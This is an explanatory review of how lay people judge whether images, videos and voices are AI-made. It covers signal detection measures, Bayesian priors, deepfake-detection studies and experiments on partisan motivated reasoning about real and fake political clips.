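# Motivated Reasoning in Lay Judgments of Whether Media Is Machine-Made

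## How people decide whether something was made by a machine

An authenticity verdict is a person's judgment that an image, video, voice or text is real or machine-made. People now make these judgments every day because AI can produce convincing deepfakes, which are videos, images or recordings, made or altered by AI, in which a person seems to say or do something they did not. Most research on these verdicts has measured their accuracy. Older research in psychology covers motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence partly by whether its conclusion is welcome. Motivated reasoning becomes relevant to authenticity verdicts when the viewer cares about the answer, as people often do with a video of a politician.

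In March 2026, during the second week of the Iran war, a rumour spread online that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had died. Tuquero's *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (2026) traced the rumour for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. After Netanyahu gave a video press briefing on March 12, people shared a still frame in which his right hand seemed to have six fingers. The hand had five, and Tuquero's *No, Netanyahu didn’t have six fingers during his press conference* (2026) attributes the apparent sixth to a trick of light on his palm. On March 15 he posted a clip of himself in a café, joking about the rumour and holding up both hands. Doubters then turned to other clues, arguing that his movements should have spilled the coffee and that a screen on the counter seemed to give the year as 2024. According to NDTV's *Israeli PM Netanyahu released a video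 ordering coffee amid death rumors*, the chatbot Grok labelled the café clip a deepfake when a user asked about it.

The better evidence came from outside the clip. The café posted its own pictures of the visit, and Tuquero matched the beams and shelves in the background to a video of the same room from September 2025. Technical analysis helped less. The deepfake detection company GetReal Security found no sign of AI, while two Northwestern University researchers got mixed results, though they read the date on the screen as 2026. Few viewers of a short clip go to this trouble. In Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026), researcher Alberto Fittarelli called verifying everything "incredibly exhausting" and said that not everyone can do it.

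So most people look, listen and decide. If looking and listening settle little, what decides the verdict?

### Two errors and two measures

People judging whether something is machine-made can make two kinds of error, and the Netanyahu rumour produced both. A false alarm is calling a real item machine-made, as the people who rejected the café clip almost certainly did. A miss is calling a machine-made item real. People made this error if they took a video posted on March 11 for news footage. It shows a man who resembles Netanyahu lying on a mound of rubble, while two workers seem to meld and another vanishes.

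People often mistake real media for deepfakes, though public worry is mostly about fakes that pass as real. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study of Twitter discussion about the Russo-Ukrainian war, in which the most frequent kind of deepfake misinformation was real media that people had called fake. Journalists make this error too. The Oregon Journalism Project published a story that a viral video of a county commissioner was a deepfake and later retracted it (The Daily Chronicle, *Oregon Democrats decried a deepfake — then the evidence fell apart*, 2026).

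The percentage of correct answers doesn't show which kind of error a person tends to make. Someone who answers "AI" every time without looking catches every fake, mislabels every real item, and scores 50% on an even mix. Signal detection theory, a set of methods psychologists use to study judgments under uncertainty, splits performance into two numbers calculated from the hit rate (the share of machine-made items a person calls machine-made) and the false-alarm rate (the share of real items the person calls machine-made).

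d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The first number, d', is sensitivity, which measures how well a person tells real from machine-made items, regardless of which answer they favour. Someone who cannot tell them apart has a d' of 0, and someone who has a d' of 1 and favours neither answer gets 69% right. The second number, c, is response bias, the tendency to favour one answer regardless of the item. With the rates defined as above, a positive c means a bias towards "real" and a negative c means a bias towards "AI".

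*Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants judged 390 deepfake videos and 390 real ones. They correctly identified 282 of the deepfakes, a hit rate of 72%, and called 82 of the real videos fake, a false-alarm rate of 21%. The corresponding z values are 0.59 and −0.81, which give a d' of 1.40 and a c of 0.11. Participants could tell the two kinds apart fairly well, and they leaned slightly towards "real".

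### How much people can tell by looking

Many results are worse than that one. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed results from the "Real or Not Quiz", an online game that Microsoft's AI for Good Lab built to raise awareness of AI images. Each game showed the player 15 images, one at a time, drawn at random from about 350 real photographs and about 700 AI-generated pictures. In the first week of August 2024, about 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgments, of which 62% were correct.

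Players correctly identified 63% of the AI images, and the totals imply that they called about 40% of the real photographs AI. That gives a d' (sensitivity) of roughly 0.6, which is weak, and a c (response bias) close to zero. The raw accuracy overstates their skill because about two thirds of the images were AI. A player who answered "AI" every time would have scored about 67%, above the average.

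Players did best with pictures of people and worst with natural and urban landscapes. Only three of more than 1,000 images had a success rate below 20%, and all three were real photographs from the United States national archives. The hardest, which 12.6% of players got right, shows American troops in Afghanistan under a helicopter whose rotor blades look frozen because of the fast shutter speed. Roca and colleagues think people have learned to associate AI with a polished, studio-like style, which would explain why players mistook striking photographs for AI and amateurish-looking AI pictures for real ones. Players were right less than half the time on faces from generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator trained on ordinary snapshots, and on inpaintings, which are real photographs in which AI has replaced one element.

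Roca and colleagues deliberately mixed easy and hard images, so the 62% accuracy they reported depends on that mix. They also expected people to do worse on images from newer generators.

Pooled figures are lower still. The newest meta-analysis (a statistical combination of many studies), *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* by Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), covers still images of faces and includes 36 studies, 51 experiments and 13,197 participants. People were right 56.1% of the time, which is reliably above chance, and were more accurate on real faces than on deepfakes. Accuracy rose to 62.2% in experiments that tried to improve detection. The studies varied a great deal, and Stockner and colleagues advise caution about the practical value of this level of accuracy.

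*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest synthesis, covering 56 papers and 86,155 participants. Overall accuracy was 55.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 62%, which includes chance. Accuracy was 57% for video, 53% for images, 52% for text and 62% for audio, though the audio figure rests on eight results and its interval runs from 38% to 83%. Diel and colleagues also pooled odds ratios, which gave 39%, clearly below chance. This discrepancy is a reason to be cautious about any single pooled number.

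*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews 30 studies whose methods differ so much that it gives ranges instead of a pooled estimate. In 17 of those studies, with 2,285 participants in total, the researchers reported no confidence that people did better than chance.

Some studies have found better results. The preregistered study *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) found that people performed above chance on both AI faces and AI voices. Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?* (2025) describes work led by Matthew Groh of Northwestern University in which people sorted about five of every six images correctly. Participants did worse than chance in the first experiment of *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (October 2025), which used faces made with ChatGPT.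 They correctly identified 20% of the synthetic faces and 62% of the real ones. Their d' was below zero because they called real photographs synthetic more often than they did the synthetic ones.

| Source | Items | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | Deepfake videos | 72% | 21% | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Roca and colleagues | AI images of many kinds | 63% | about 40% | about 0.6 | about 0 |
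| *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* | ChatGPT-made faces | 20% | 38% | −0.5 | 0.6 |

Much of the spread in that table comes from the experimenters' choice of fakes. For good current fakes of the sort people argue over, untrained viewers' judgments seem to be somewhere between uninformative and modestly informative.

Response bias also varies, and people are poor judges of their own. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), one group judged pictures of everyday life and another judged pictures of sensitive, high-stakes scenes. Asked which way they lean when they cannot decide, 70% of the first group and 89% of the second answered "AI". Yet both groups did worse on AI images (58% and 40% right) than on the whole set (69% and 60%), so they made misses at a higher rate than false alarms, which means their answers leaned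 towards "real". The bias can also change over time. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, studied a Reddit forum where members guess whether media is real, and found that over about a year real posts became steadily more likely to be judged "AI".

### Weak evidence and the prior

What a person should conclude from a weak impression depends on what they thought beforehand, and Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this exact. Suppose a clip looks fake to viewers who are right 60% of the time on real and fake clips alike. Of every 100 fake clips, 60 look fake to them, and so do 40 of every 100 real ones. The likelihood ratio is 60/40, or 1.5: a clip is one and a half times as likely to give this impression if it is fake as if it is real. In its odds form the rule is one multiplication:

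odds of fake after looking = odds of fake before looking × likelihood ratio

A person's prior is how likely they think something is before looking at the item itself. Odds are the probability that the clip is fake divided by the probability that it is real. A viewer with a 20% prior that the clip is fake starts at odds of 0.25, multiplies by the likelihood ratio of 1.5 to get 0.375, and ends at 27%. A viewer with a 70% prior starts at odds of 2.33 and ends at 3.5, or 78%. If viewers were right 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio would be 95/5, or 19, and the two viewers would end at 83% and 98%.

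| Prior that the clip is fake | After "looks fake", viewers right 60% of the time | After "looks fake", viewers right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 83% |
| 70% | 78% | 98% |

If the two viewers can tell real clips from fakes 95% of the time, both conclude that the clip is fake. If they are right only 60% of the time, they reach opposite verdicts, even though they saw the same clip, had the same impression and reasoned correctly. They begin 50 percentage points apart and end 50 points apart. Bringing the first viewer even to 50% would take a likelihood ratio of 4, which means being right 80% of the time on both real and fake clips. The 60% figure is realistic. It corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and the hit and false-alarm rates in the "Real or Not" game give a ratio a little under 1.6. The 95% figure is about what Roca and colleagues report for their detection software.

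The prior shows up in response bias as well. If both errors cost the same, a viewer gets the most verdicts right by answering "fake" only when the likelihood ratio is higher than the prior odds that the clip is real. Signal detection theory usually assumes that the impressions from real and fake clips follow two bell curves of equal width, and under that assumption the best leaning is

c = ln(prior odds that the clip is real) / d'

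Because d' is in the denominator, the prior has a larger effect on c when sensitivity is low. Viewers who are right 60% of the time when they lean neither way have a d' of 0.51. If they start with a 70% prior that a clip is fake, their best c is −1.7, and they call about 92% of real clips fake. With the same prior but a d' of 3.29, which corresponds to 95% accuracy, their best c is −0.3 and they call about 8% of real clips fake. Careful reasoning therefore produces a strong leaning towards "AI" in a suspicious person who has trouble telling real clips from fake ones, even with no motive to reach that answer.

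A prior can also rest on information rather than prejudice. People who thought Netanyahu was dead could point to his absence from a military cabinet meeting on March 11 and to a visit by two American envoys that had fallen through. This was poor evidence that he had died, but it was still some information, and it did not come from visual details such as pixels or fingers.

### What motive adds

The social psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the standard account in a 1990 article, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*. She distinguished wanting to reach an accurate conclusion from wanting to reach a particular one. She argued that people who want a particular conclusion try to build a case that would look reasonable to an impartial observer, and they reach that conclusion only if they can find enough support for it. The bias affects which memories they search and which rules of inference they apply.

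In the odds formula, motivated reasoning makes the likelihood ratio depend on how welcome the conclusion is. For example, two viewers watch a clip of a senator accepting a bribe. Both start with a 20% prior that it is fake, and it looks fake to both. One is indifferent to the senator, gives that impression its proper likelihood ratio of 1.5, and ends at 27%. The other supports the senator and would be relieved if the clip were fake, so treats the impression as six times as likely from a fake as from a real clip. The supporter's odds rise from 0.25 to 1.5, a probability of 60%, and the supporter judges the clip fake. If the clip showed a politician the supporter dislikes, with the same prior and impression, the supporter would decide that anyone can look odd on a phone video, use a ratio of 1, and stay at 20%. The impression is equally good evidence in both cases, but the supporter's ratio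 falls from 6 to 1 because the second clip is congenial, meaning favourable to the viewer's own side, and the first is not.

Motive can also affect how people search for clues, even when they weigh each clue correctly. Three independent clues with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each multiply to about 3.4, enough to raise a 20% prior to 46%. Someone who wants a clip to be fake can keep looking until they find three, and ignore the things that look right. The jump from the fingers to the coffee to the date on the screen would fit this pattern, but it would equally fit someone who was already very sure it was fake and expected to find clues.

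Most of the evidence is ambiguous in this way. The supporter who ended at 60% started from a 20% prior and gave the evidence an inflated weight of 6. Someone with a 50% prior and an honest weight of 1.5 also ends at exactly 60%, so the verdict alone doesn't show how a person reached it. Reviews of the psychology of fake news have the same problem. In *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news*, Kwek, Peh and colleagues (2023) collect many findings that people more readily believe news that fits their existing views and dismiss news that clashes with their politics. They conclude that it is too early to rule out motivated reasoning. But a person with no stake who applied Bayes' rule to a strong prior would show the same pattern. Strong priors could also explain why, in experiments, partisans call real scandal videos of their own politicians fake more often than videos of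 the other side's.

People can weigh the same evidence differently for honest reasons. Someone who has watched one politician for years, for example, may read that face better than a stranger's. A prior belief may itself come from earlier motivated reasoning. To separate motivated reasoning from the effect of prior beliefs, an experimenter has to measure or fix what people believe in advance, then vary only whether they would like the answer.

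## Real scandal videos that partisans call fake

The best-known evidence that partisans reject genuine footage comes from Barari, Lucas and Munger's *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (*Journal of Politics*, 2025). They ran two survey experiments in autumn 2020 with a nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans. They did not fix participants' beliefs beforehand, so the results can't isolate motive, but they show how wide the gap between the parties can be and which videos produce it.

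### An invented scandal in a news feed

In the first experiment, people scrolled through a Facebook-like feed of real stories about the 2020 Democratic presidential primary. Some feeds also included an invented scandal about one of the candidates, Senator Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a text headline or a comedy sketch that made clear an impersonator was performing. Other feeds included a real attack ad against Warren or no added item. Barari and colleagues hired a professional Warren impersonator and modelled her lines on past hot-mic incidents involving Democratic politicians. They deliberately kept the lines plausible, according to Nieman Lab, which quoted a preprint of the article.

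The deepfake video deceived 42% of the people who saw it, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The audio deceived 44% and the headline 42%, so video had no measurable advantage. In the preprint, whose figures differ a little from the published ones, the deepfake deceived 47%, but 30% of those who saw the openly acted sketch also thought the scandal was probably real. Much of the deception came from the believable story, and the technology added less.

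Republicans were more likely than Democrats to believe the fake Warren scandal, and the format made little difference within either party. This partisan gap matters for interpreting the second experiment.

### Eight clips to sort

In the second experiment, the same people judged whether each of eight news videos was real or a deepfake. Barari and colleagues varied how many of the eight were fake. They gave some people a short media-literacy lesson beforehand, or told them whether their earlier feed had contained a deepfake. These measures sometimes helped, but only somewhat.

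Overall accuracy in the preprint was 55%, about the same as the pooled figures from the meta-analyses. People who knew a lot about politics did best, at 60%, although political knowledge had not helped in the first experiment, where participants weren't asked to look for fakes. Political knowledge, digital literacy and a habit of reflecting before answering improved accuracy about equally across all the clips. By contrast, Democrats and Republicans did almost equally well on the deepfakes but differed sharply on the real clips.

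| Genuine clip | How it portrays the politician | Democrats who judged it authentic | Republicans who judged it authentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama talking to Russia's president, Dmitry Medvedev | Badly | 20% | 50% |
| Donald Trump calling Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, "Tim Apple" | Badly | 87% | 51% |
| Trump urging Americans to take care during the COVID-19 pandemic | Well | 58% | 81% |

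The Tim Cook figures come from the preprint, and the others come from the university's account of the published results. The Obama clip dates from 2012, when an open microphone caught him telling Medvedev that he would have more flexibility after his election. His supporters would prefer not to believe a scandal like this. The COVID clip, which is not a scandal, shows Trump saying something that most Democrats agreed with, yet Democrats were the ones who doubted the clip. False alarms therefore rose both when a clip embarrassed the viewer's own side and when it made the other side look good.

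Half of Republicans also failed to recognise the Obama clip as authentic, even though it suited their politics. Party explains the 30-point gap between the two groups, but something about the recording made it hard for both to judge.

### Why the parties split on real clips

People were best at spotting a deepfake of Trump announcing his resignation before the 2020 election, which 89% caught, and worst at spotting one of Hillary Clinton making a mild point about her opponent's tax plan in a debate, which 21% caught. In general, the more sensational the fake, the more often people spotted it. Democrats and Republicans both knew that Trump had not resigned, and neither had reason to doubt that Clinton would criticise a tax plan. On clips like these, the two parties start with similar expectations and reach similar verdicts, whether right or wrong.

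A genuine scandal is different because the parties already disagree about the person in it. Republicans found it easier to imagine Obama hinting at a private arrangement with Russia, and Democrats found it harder to imagine Trump recommending caution about a virus he had often played down. Real events, unlike invented clips, also have a history of news coverage. Barari and colleagues point out that both left-leaning and right-leaning outlets had covered these events, which should have helped everyone recognise them. Exposure may still have differed by party, since supporters have good reason to keep replaying an opponent's blunder for years.

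The choice of fakes probably contributed too. Another research team later reused six of them, including Boris Johnson endorsing his opponent, Trump announcing the end of AIDS, and Obama warning that enemies can make it look as if anyone is saying anything. Believing these six rarely meant accepting something damaging about one's own party. Believing the fake Warren scandal did mean that for Democrats, and the parties split over it. Most likely, the gap follows partisan content, and most of that content in the second experiment was in the real clips.

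When viewers can barely tell real clips from fake ones, a five-point difference in their prior belief that a clip is fake is enough to produce the whole 30-point Obama gap. Accuracy of 55% corresponds to a d' of about 0.25 for someone who leans neither way. If viewers have that sensitivity and always give the answer they think more probable, the formula for the best leaning given earlier predicts that 50% of them will judge a real clip authentic when they start with a 51% prior that it is fake. With a 56% prior, only 20% will. The calculation is crude, since it gives everyone in a party the same prior and treats all clips as equally hard to judge.

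Nieman Lab proposes another explanation, that some people took "fake" partly to mean "misleading". A Democrat might accept that Trump really gave the COVID speech and still call the clip fake because it misrepresents his months of statements to the contrary. The wording of the task makes this hard to rule out, but it fits the Obama clip less well, since people can more easily just deny that a recording of their own side is real. Lucas calls the pattern partisan motivated reasoning, though the experiment can't establish that.

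### The voice and the words

If partisanship can influence people's judgments when evidence is weak, it matters how much evidence a video offers. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, using five preregistered experiments with 2,215 people. They mainly used 32 short speeches by Trump and Joe Biden, half of them real. For each fake, they wrote a script, had a voice actor record it, and used lip-syncing software to match the mouth in real footage to the new words.

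In the first experiment, 501 people, split almost evenly between the parties, judged the speeches in seven formats. They knew that half were fabricated, and they learned the right answer after each one. Accuracy was 57% on transcripts, 64% on silent video, 69% on silent video with subtitles, 81% on audio and 86% on video with sound. Another 41,313 people who found the test online scored 43% on transcripts and 83% on video with sound. Groh and colleagues conclude that people rely more on how a politician speaks than on what the politician says.

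The design limits that conclusion. Groh and colleagues balanced the speeches so that half of the real ones and half of the fabricated ones clashed with the speaker's known views. Checking whether a speech matched the speaker's politics would therefore help viewers little, so scores near chance on transcripts are unsurprising. The experiment shows that voices and faces carried useful information. It is weaker evidence of how much people rely on content when the voice and face offer no clues, or when the speech is scandalous and one party would rather not believe it.

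Sound helped people less once the voices improved. In the second experiment, run in June 2023, Groh and colleagues improved the fakes and made two versions of each, one with an actor's voice and one with a voice cloned by a text-to-speech program. People caught 83% of the fakes with an actor's voice and 72% of those with a cloned voice. They correctly judged 86% of the real speeches to be real. In the third experiment, where all the fakes had cloned voices, accuracy was 58% on transcripts, 65% on audio alone and 74% on video with sound.

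Pictures can also make a false voice more believable. In their fourth experiment, Groh and colleagues dubbed actors' voices over genuine footage of politicians and asked people whether the voice was the politician's own. Accuracy was about 80% with or without the picture, but people answered "actor" 55% of the time when they only heard the clips and 45% when they also saw them.

Groh and colleagues reused twelve clips from Barari's study, six real and six fake, in their second experiment. Participants correctly identified 85% of the real clips and 83% of the fakes, far above the 55% for Barari's respondents in 2020. Groh's participants, recruited through a paid research platform, had to watch at least 15 seconds before answering, while Barari's respondents were scrolling through a feed. Nobody has tested whether this explains the gap, but the gap suggests that how well people tell real clips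 from fake ones depends on viewing conditions as well as on the clip.

Even under these better conditions, the Obama recording was the real clip people most often got wrong. The sample was 63% Democratic and 22% Republican, so the party split found in 2020 would lead us to expect a poor result. The recording may also be hard for anyone to judge, since an overheard exchange has few of the familiar features of a speech. Groh and colleagues did not report verdicts by party. They had planned to look for motivated reasoning in the first experiment by comparing the viewer's party, the speaker's party and the content of the speech, but dropped the analysis because they decided it would not test the hypothesis directly.

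Content still mattered for the fakes people caught most and least often. They caught two fakes 97% of the time, one in which Trump announces the end of AIDS and one in which he says that deepfakes could make him say ridiculous things. They most often missed a fake in which a cloned Trump voice describes his phenomenal respect for women, which sounds much like things he has said.

### "He would never say that"

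People who reject a clip because its content seems out of character are using what psychologists call the expectancy violation heuristic, a rule of thumb that makes a message less credible when it departs from what the audience expects of its source. Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025) looked for unprompted use of this heuristic in *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?* They showed 601 Americans a video of Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, and asked for their thoughts without mentioning authenticity. Each person saw either a genuine video or one of three deepfakes. In one deepfake, Pelosi says that Democrats and Republicans should come closer together, as she had said in reality. In the other two, she attacks her own party or praises the Republicans.

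About 70% of the people who saw the plausible deepfake accepted it as authentic, compared with 38.5% of those who saw an implausible one. Hameleers and colleagues sorted the reasons people gave for doubt. A mismatch with Pelosi's known opinions accounted for 47% of doubts about the implausible videos and 6% of doubts about the plausible one. One person wrote, "I don't believe for a second that she would say something like this."

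Viewers cited signs of manipulation, such as an unnatural voice or mouth, in 42% of doubts about the implausible videos but 16% of doubts about the plausible one. Yet Hameleers and colleagues had made all three deepfakes from the same footage with the same techniques, and viewers rated the videos as similar in quality. The words spoken in the videos had changed how artificial the picture seemed. Someone who mentions the lips may have noticed them only after deciding that Pelosi couldn't have said it, so it is risky to take people's own accounts of visual clues at face value.

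Some viewers of the plausible deepfake noticed that something was off but took it as evidence that the politician was insincere rather than that the video was fake. One wrote, "She looked a little weird, like she was saying this under duress." Others thought she was reading a script.

An earlier experiment with 829 people, reported in *They would never say anything like this! Reasons to doubt political deepfakes* (2024), supports a similar conclusion. The researchers forged a politician's speech to carry a radical right-wing populist message. Participants struggled to tell it from an authentic video, and when they doubted it, they were more likely to do so because it seemed far from reality than because of technical glitches.

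The expectation rule is sensible for absurd fakes, but it leads people to miss tame fakes such as the Clinton clip and to call surprising but real videos fake. Scandals make news largely because they are surprising, so the rule should fail most often on genuine scandals. Partisans on each side can apply the same rule and still disagree, because they have different ideas of what is in character for Obama or Trump and so find different clips unbelievable.

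Hameleers and colleagues found no such split, as Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to accept the deepfakes. Dislike for Pelosi was the reason for rejecting the video in only 4% of all responses, while 36% contained arguments about its accuracy. These percentages are weak evidence against motive, because people seldom write that they rejected something because it was unwelcome. The study does show that the expectation rule can operate without a visible party gap.

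Recognising an implausible fake doesn't necessarily protect its target. *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* reports that plausible deepfakes were substantially more credible than implausible ones, but the implausible ones did more to delegitimise the politician they depicted.

### What newer deepfakes change

Barari and colleagues collected their data in 2020, when convincing fakes were difficult to make. Party has little room to affect judgments when real and fake clips are easy to tell apart. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024), 204 people judged real and deepfaked videos of Biden with an average sensitivity (d') of 2.84, equivalent to 92% accuracy for someone with no bias towards either answer. Sensitivity did not differ significantly by party, ideology or opinion of Biden. Participants were biased towards answering "deepfake"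 overall. The difference in this bias between the parties fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.066), so a small gap is still possible.

There is little evidence that Democrats and Republicans differ more in their judgments when fakes are harder to detect, although prior beliefs should then have more influence. Kumar, Burtscher and Eckhardt (2025), in *Role of Partisanship in Detection of Political Audio-visual Deepfakes*, surveyed 400 American voters about deepfakes of the two leading candidates in the 2024 presidential election. They found that the deepfakes were highly deceptive and that party had a statistically significant but limited effect. Progressives were the only ideological group to do better than the others. People were no more likely to detect a deepfake that clashed with their politics than one that suited them. This supports the 2020 finding that partisanship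 has little effect on verdicts about fakes, using material that, unlike most of Barari's fakes, came from a bitter campaign.

*The Deepfake Effect* (Kumar, Burtscher and Eckhardt, 2025) reports preliminary results from a survey of 400 voters, who frequently mistook authentic political recordings for deepfakes. The researchers have so far found no sign that loyalty to one's own group or suspicion of the other group caused these mistakes. They did find early evidence of a frequency illusion, in which people who have recently noticed deepfakes start to see them everywhere. If that holds up, some of the mistakes come from a general suspicion that both parties share.

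In the Utah Valley University study *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, Amacher, Banner and colleagues (2026) asked 632 Americans how they would vote on a ballot measure, showed each of them one video for or against it, and asked again. Two of the four videos were real, and two were AI-generated versions that students made with publicly available tools. The picture gave viewers almost no clues to whether a video was real. The researchers waited until after the second vote question to tell participants that the video might be a deepfake, then asked whether they thought it was, with "unsure" as an option.

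Of the people who had seen a deepfake, 16.4% identified it and 58.7% thought it was real. Correct identification ranged only from 15% to 19% across Democrats, Republicans and independents. Across deepfakes and real videos, 19.3% of answers were "deepfake". If about half the participants saw each kind, people called roughly 22% of the real videos deepfakes, a higher share than for the deepfakes, though the difference could be chance. These viewers had essentially no ability to tell deepfakes from real videos, and most defaulted to "real".

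Detection may be getting worse over time. Kaye Banner, one of the researchers, said in a presentation covered by KUER's *Think you can spot a deepfake?* (2026) that the 2026 result was significantly lower than in the university's study two years earlier. A comparison with Groh's fifth experiment, from December 2023, also suggests a decline. In that experiment, 200 people wrote down whatever came to mind about a clip, and they voiced suspicion about a deepfake video with a cloned voice in 32% of cases, against 6% for real videos. The Utah participants identified half as many deepfakes even after a direct warning. But the materials differed a great deal, because Groh's participants heard two presidents whose voices they knew well and the Utah participants had no such help.

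Viewers of the Utah videos also couldn't use the expectation rule. The deepfakes closely matched the real videos, and the federal housing assistance programme they discussed was fictional, so viewers had no past statements to compare them with. Amacher and colleagues chose this subject to avoid stirring strong feelings. Equal scores across the parties are therefore to be expected, and they don't show that Democrats and Republicans would agree on whether an equally convincing video of one of their own leaders taking a bribe was real.

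## Motive, prior knowledge or inattention: experiments that try to tell them apart

Democrats and Republicans could disagree about the Obama recording for at least three reasons. They may be protecting their own side, and so want more proof of an embarrassing clip than of a flattering one, which researchers call identity protection. They may know different things because they follow different news, and each party may be judging sensibly by what it knows, which is called differential knowledge. Or they may not be thinking hard, and may give whichever answer feels right, which for a partisan is often the one that favors their side. This last explanation is called inattention or laziness.

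Motive, prior knowledge and inattention could each explain a gap between the parties. Partisan motives and prior knowledge both shift response bias, while inattention should mainly lower sensitivity, though inattentive people may also guess along party lines. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to equalise what people know or change how hard they think.

| Account | If everyone knew the same things | If people thought harder |
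|---|---|---|
| Identity protection | The party gap would remain | The gap would stay or grow, because people would use their reasoning to defend their side |
| Differential knowledge | The gap would disappear | The gap would change little, because thinking adds no new facts |
| Inattention | Some gap might remain, from partisan hunches | The gap would shrink and accuracy would rise |

Nearly all the experiments that attempt this use written claims rather than video.

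### A message that should teach nothing

One way to isolate motive is to give people evidence they should learn nothing from and see whether they draw a conclusion anyway. Thaler did this in *The Fake News Effect* (2020) with Americans recruited on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online labour market. Of these, 987 passed his attention checks and 897 rated one party above the other.

In one of Thaler's questions, participants learned that the United States had 54 murders and manslaughters per million people in 2008, before Obama took office, and had to guess the rate for 2016. Thaler asked for their median belief, the number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. Better guesses earned points, which raised their chance of winning a $10 bonus.

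Suppose a participant answers 50. The computer then secretly picks a source at random, either True News, which always tells the truth, or Fake News, which always lies. The participant reads, "The answer is greater than your previous guess of 50," and states the chance, from 0 to 10 in 10, that the message came from True News. Honest answers again earn the most points on average.

True News sends this message if the answer is above 50, and Fake News sends it if the answer is below 50. The participant has just said that these are equally likely, so

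P("greater" | True News) = P(answer above 50) = 1/2

P("greater" | Fake News) = P(answer below 50) = 1/2

The likelihood ratio is 1, so by Bayes' rule the message should not change the odds that the source is truthful, and neither should a "less than" message. This holds however partisan the participant's beliefs are. A Republican who thinks crime soared might answer 70 and a Democrat who thinks it fell might answer 40, but each gets a message about their own number. A tendency to update too little or to cling to existing beliefs wouldn't favour either message.

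Participants still thought messages that suited their party were 9.1 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages that didn't (standard error 0.6 points). The difference appeared on eight of the nine political topics, which included climate change, gun laws and racial discrimination, and was larger among people who rated the two parties further apart. Trust in messages about neutral matters, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between.

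A nine-point effect of motive on trust could be enough to produce the 30-point gap over the Obama clip. Trust in the political messages averaged 57%, with roughly 53% for unwelcome messages and 62% for welcome ones, a difference that multiplies the odds by about 1.45. If viewers judge clips correctly 60% of the time by looking, a look changes the odds by a similar factor of 1.5. Suppose two viewers both thought a clip 51% likely to be fake, and a motive of this size then acted on one of them. That viewer would end at 60%, and the nine-point difference between the two would exceed the five points that could by themselves account for the Obama gap. Motive may, however, act differently on a video than on a murder statistic.

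Participants also trusted Fake News more than True News on political topics, by 6 points. People whose politics had led them to guess too high were more willing to believe that the answer was even higher, and only Fake News would send that message. Thaler found no such pattern on neutral topics. He also found that differences in how people trusted welcome and unwelcome messages accounted for 13% of the variation in their starting beliefs, compared with 7% for age, income, education and the other non-political characteristics he recorded. This is a correlation, but it supports the suspicion that some apparent prior knowledge comes from earlier motivated reasoning.

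Thaler tested several rival explanations. Participants may have given their average belief instead of their median, but the result held among guesses exactly halfway between the person's lower and upper bounds. They may also have been cheering for their party without meaning it. Their first guess would then already have included the cheering, leaving them no reason to move further, yet those who could guess again moved more often towards their party's answer. Thaler could less easily exclude the possibility that people's first guesses were less partisan than their real beliefs, perhaps because the second page made them think again. A message in their party's direction would then really be informative. Participants spent about the same time on welcome and unwelcome messages, which counts somewhat against this. The main results held in a preregistered replication a year later.

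### Loyalties assigned by chance

Thaler neutralised prior beliefs by building each message around them, while Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) did so by assigning participants new loyalties. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* describes how they gave more than 600 Americans a fake personality test, like those that circulate on social media. Participants were told that the test placed them on Team Spain, Team Greece or no team, but the placement was random. They then judged whether statements were true or false. Some statements flattered Spain (such as that it has more Nobel laureates than Greece) and others flattered Greece.

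People more readily accepted statements that favoured their team and rejected those that didn't. Differences in knowledge do not explain this, because members of Team Spain knew no more about Spain, on average, than members of Team Greece. Team membership shifted people's threshold for calling something true, which corresponds to response bias.

This is strong evidence that loyalty alone can produce the bias, even when it is only a few minutes old. But it doesn't show how much of the gap between real Democrats and Republicans comes from loyalty and how much from knowledge. Random teams remove the contribution of knowledge, and they replace an attachment people may have held for decades with one they can easily drop. The bias could be larger among real partisans, and differences in knowledge could add to it.

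In an earlier paper, *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*, Gawronski, Ng and Luke treated people's ability to tell true from false as separate from their readiness to accept whatever suits their side. According to PsyPost, Gawronski leaned towards a different explanation for the partisan difference in that work, attributing it to overconfidence and people's failure to see the limits of their own knowledge.

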